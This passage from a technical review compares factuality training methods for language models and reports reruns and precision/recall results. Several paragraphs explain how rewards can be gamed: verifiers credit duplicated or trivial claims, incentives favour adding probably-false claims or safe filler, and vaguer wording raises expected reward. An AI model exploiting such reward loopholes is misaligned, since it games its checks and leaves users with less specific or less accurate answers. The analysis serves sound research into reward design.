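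Repetition is a separate problem. In one FactAlign biography, VeriScore twice credited the statement that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, because the extractor had produced it once with "a" and once with "an". In an answer from Meta's method, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims. A relevance filter isn't designed to catch either error, although Core would remove the duplicate.

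### How much the comparison rules out

The failure to find improvement is weaker evidence about Meta's method than about the others. Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, which had updated all of the model's weights. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, well within the variation between batches, so the model had little chance to exploit the reward or benefit from it. This run therefore cannot refute either the large published gain in precision or the turn to general statements that Chen and colleagues described.

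The other methods were also at a disadvantage. FLAME is meant to fine-tune a model on its own answers to factual prompts, so that it doesn't learn to state things it doesn't know, but in this comparison the answers came from a different model, Llama-2-70B. KnowRL and FAITH were trained on short questions, which gave them little chance of improving biographies. Each method had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

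Amatya and colleagues also tested the methods in their original settings, where the results were less negative. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its starting model and 6% more supported ones. A factuality method should achieve both, and this result counts against any general conclusion that such training only makes models say less.

Their own FactAlign run, on the much smaller Gemma-2B, went badly. Average length fell from 705 to 593 words, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, so the shorter answers contained slightly more claims (about 59 instead of 54). Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. This fits the incentive in FactAlign's response labels, which can favour adding a claim even if it is probably false. The run also left out the general training data that the original method mixes in, which the FactAlign paper found to matter.

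FLAME was retrained at its original size of 70 billion parameters. Its biographies scored 2.6 points higher on FActScore than those of a model with ordinary preference tuning, about half the published advantage. But GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers in only 37.7% of comparisons with that model, while the FLAME paper reports 51.2%. Adjusting for length raised the figure only to 38.6%, so brevity does not explain the loss. The reward models might explain it, because they were substitutes for the unreleased originals.

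The finding of no improvement also depends partly on the evidence used to check the biographies. Those from Meta's method were slightly less precise than the untrained model's when checked against web search results, but significantly more precise when checked against the subject's Wikipedia article.

### Two more comparisons from 2026

*Only Say What You Know* also reports precision and recall separately for its reruns of Binary RAR and a VeriScore reward, but it does not report claim counts. The VeriScore reward included terms for detail and relevance. The table gives percentages averaged over the five sets of prompts.

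| Model | Precision: before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Recall: before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

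The Llama models' F1 improved because they gave more supported claims, not because they became more precise. This is odd for Binary RAR, which gives no credit for additional claims. The increase probably came from supervised fine-tuning, which the Llama models, unlike the Qwen models, first went through to learn to reason before answering. Recall rose by nearly the same amount under both rewards, which is consistent with this explanation.

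Binary RAR left Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies unchanged because training hardly affected either precision (30.7% to 29.6%) or recall (65.2% to 66.1%). The rerun did produce more cautious answers on FACTORY's hard prompts, where precision rose by 5.6 points and recall fell by 9.5.

The step-labelling method from *Only Say What You Know* lost much less recall for its gain in precision. On Qwen3-8B, precision rose by about 10 points and recall fell by 3 to 6, depending on the version. The answers were 63% shorter, so much of the deleted text must have contained unsupported claims or no claims at all, unless the answers had many more supported claims than the recall measure counts.

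Liu and Wang compared the published results of Meta's method with their own measurements of the untrained model, without retraining the method themselves. On biographies, this makes Meta's method seem to raise precision only from 45.7% to 47.1%, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the same 47.1% against a starting point of 25.9%. Because the figures come from different evaluations, readers can't tell from them how much better Liu and Wang's own result of 65.9% is than Meta's.

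Their reward is more informative than this comparison. The model lists its claims with a confidence score for each, and the reward is

Σ (z_k − ε)

where z_k is 1 if claim k is supported and 0 otherwise, and ε is a fixed charge per claim, set at 0.6. A claim with probability p adds p − 0.6 on average, so it is worth making if p is above 0.6. Unlike the threshold under a precision-only reward, this one does not rise as the model drops its weaker claims. For the politician in the earlier example, the model would keep the six claims with probabilities of 0.70 or more. With ε at 1, no claim could raise the reward, and Liu and Wang found that this value made the model overly conservative and lowered recall.

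Summing the rewards for individual claims further encourages filler, because every safe claim adds almost 0.4. Liu and Wang therefore give the whole answer −1 if its score for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness to the model's reasoning is too low. At inference, the model also drops claims in which its confidence is below 0.8. They report that recall stayed competitive with the untrained model's on FactRBench, a benchmark that supplies reference facts for each question.

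None of these checks measures specificity. One worked example that Liu and Wang used to create training data is about the strike before Chicago's Haymarket Riot of 1886. It assigns 0.4 confidence to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several, and the final answer uses "several". The vaguer word is justified here because, as the example notes, the sources disagree. But if the model had been 90% sure of "two", replacing it with "several" would still have raised the expected reward, from 0.30 to 0.35.
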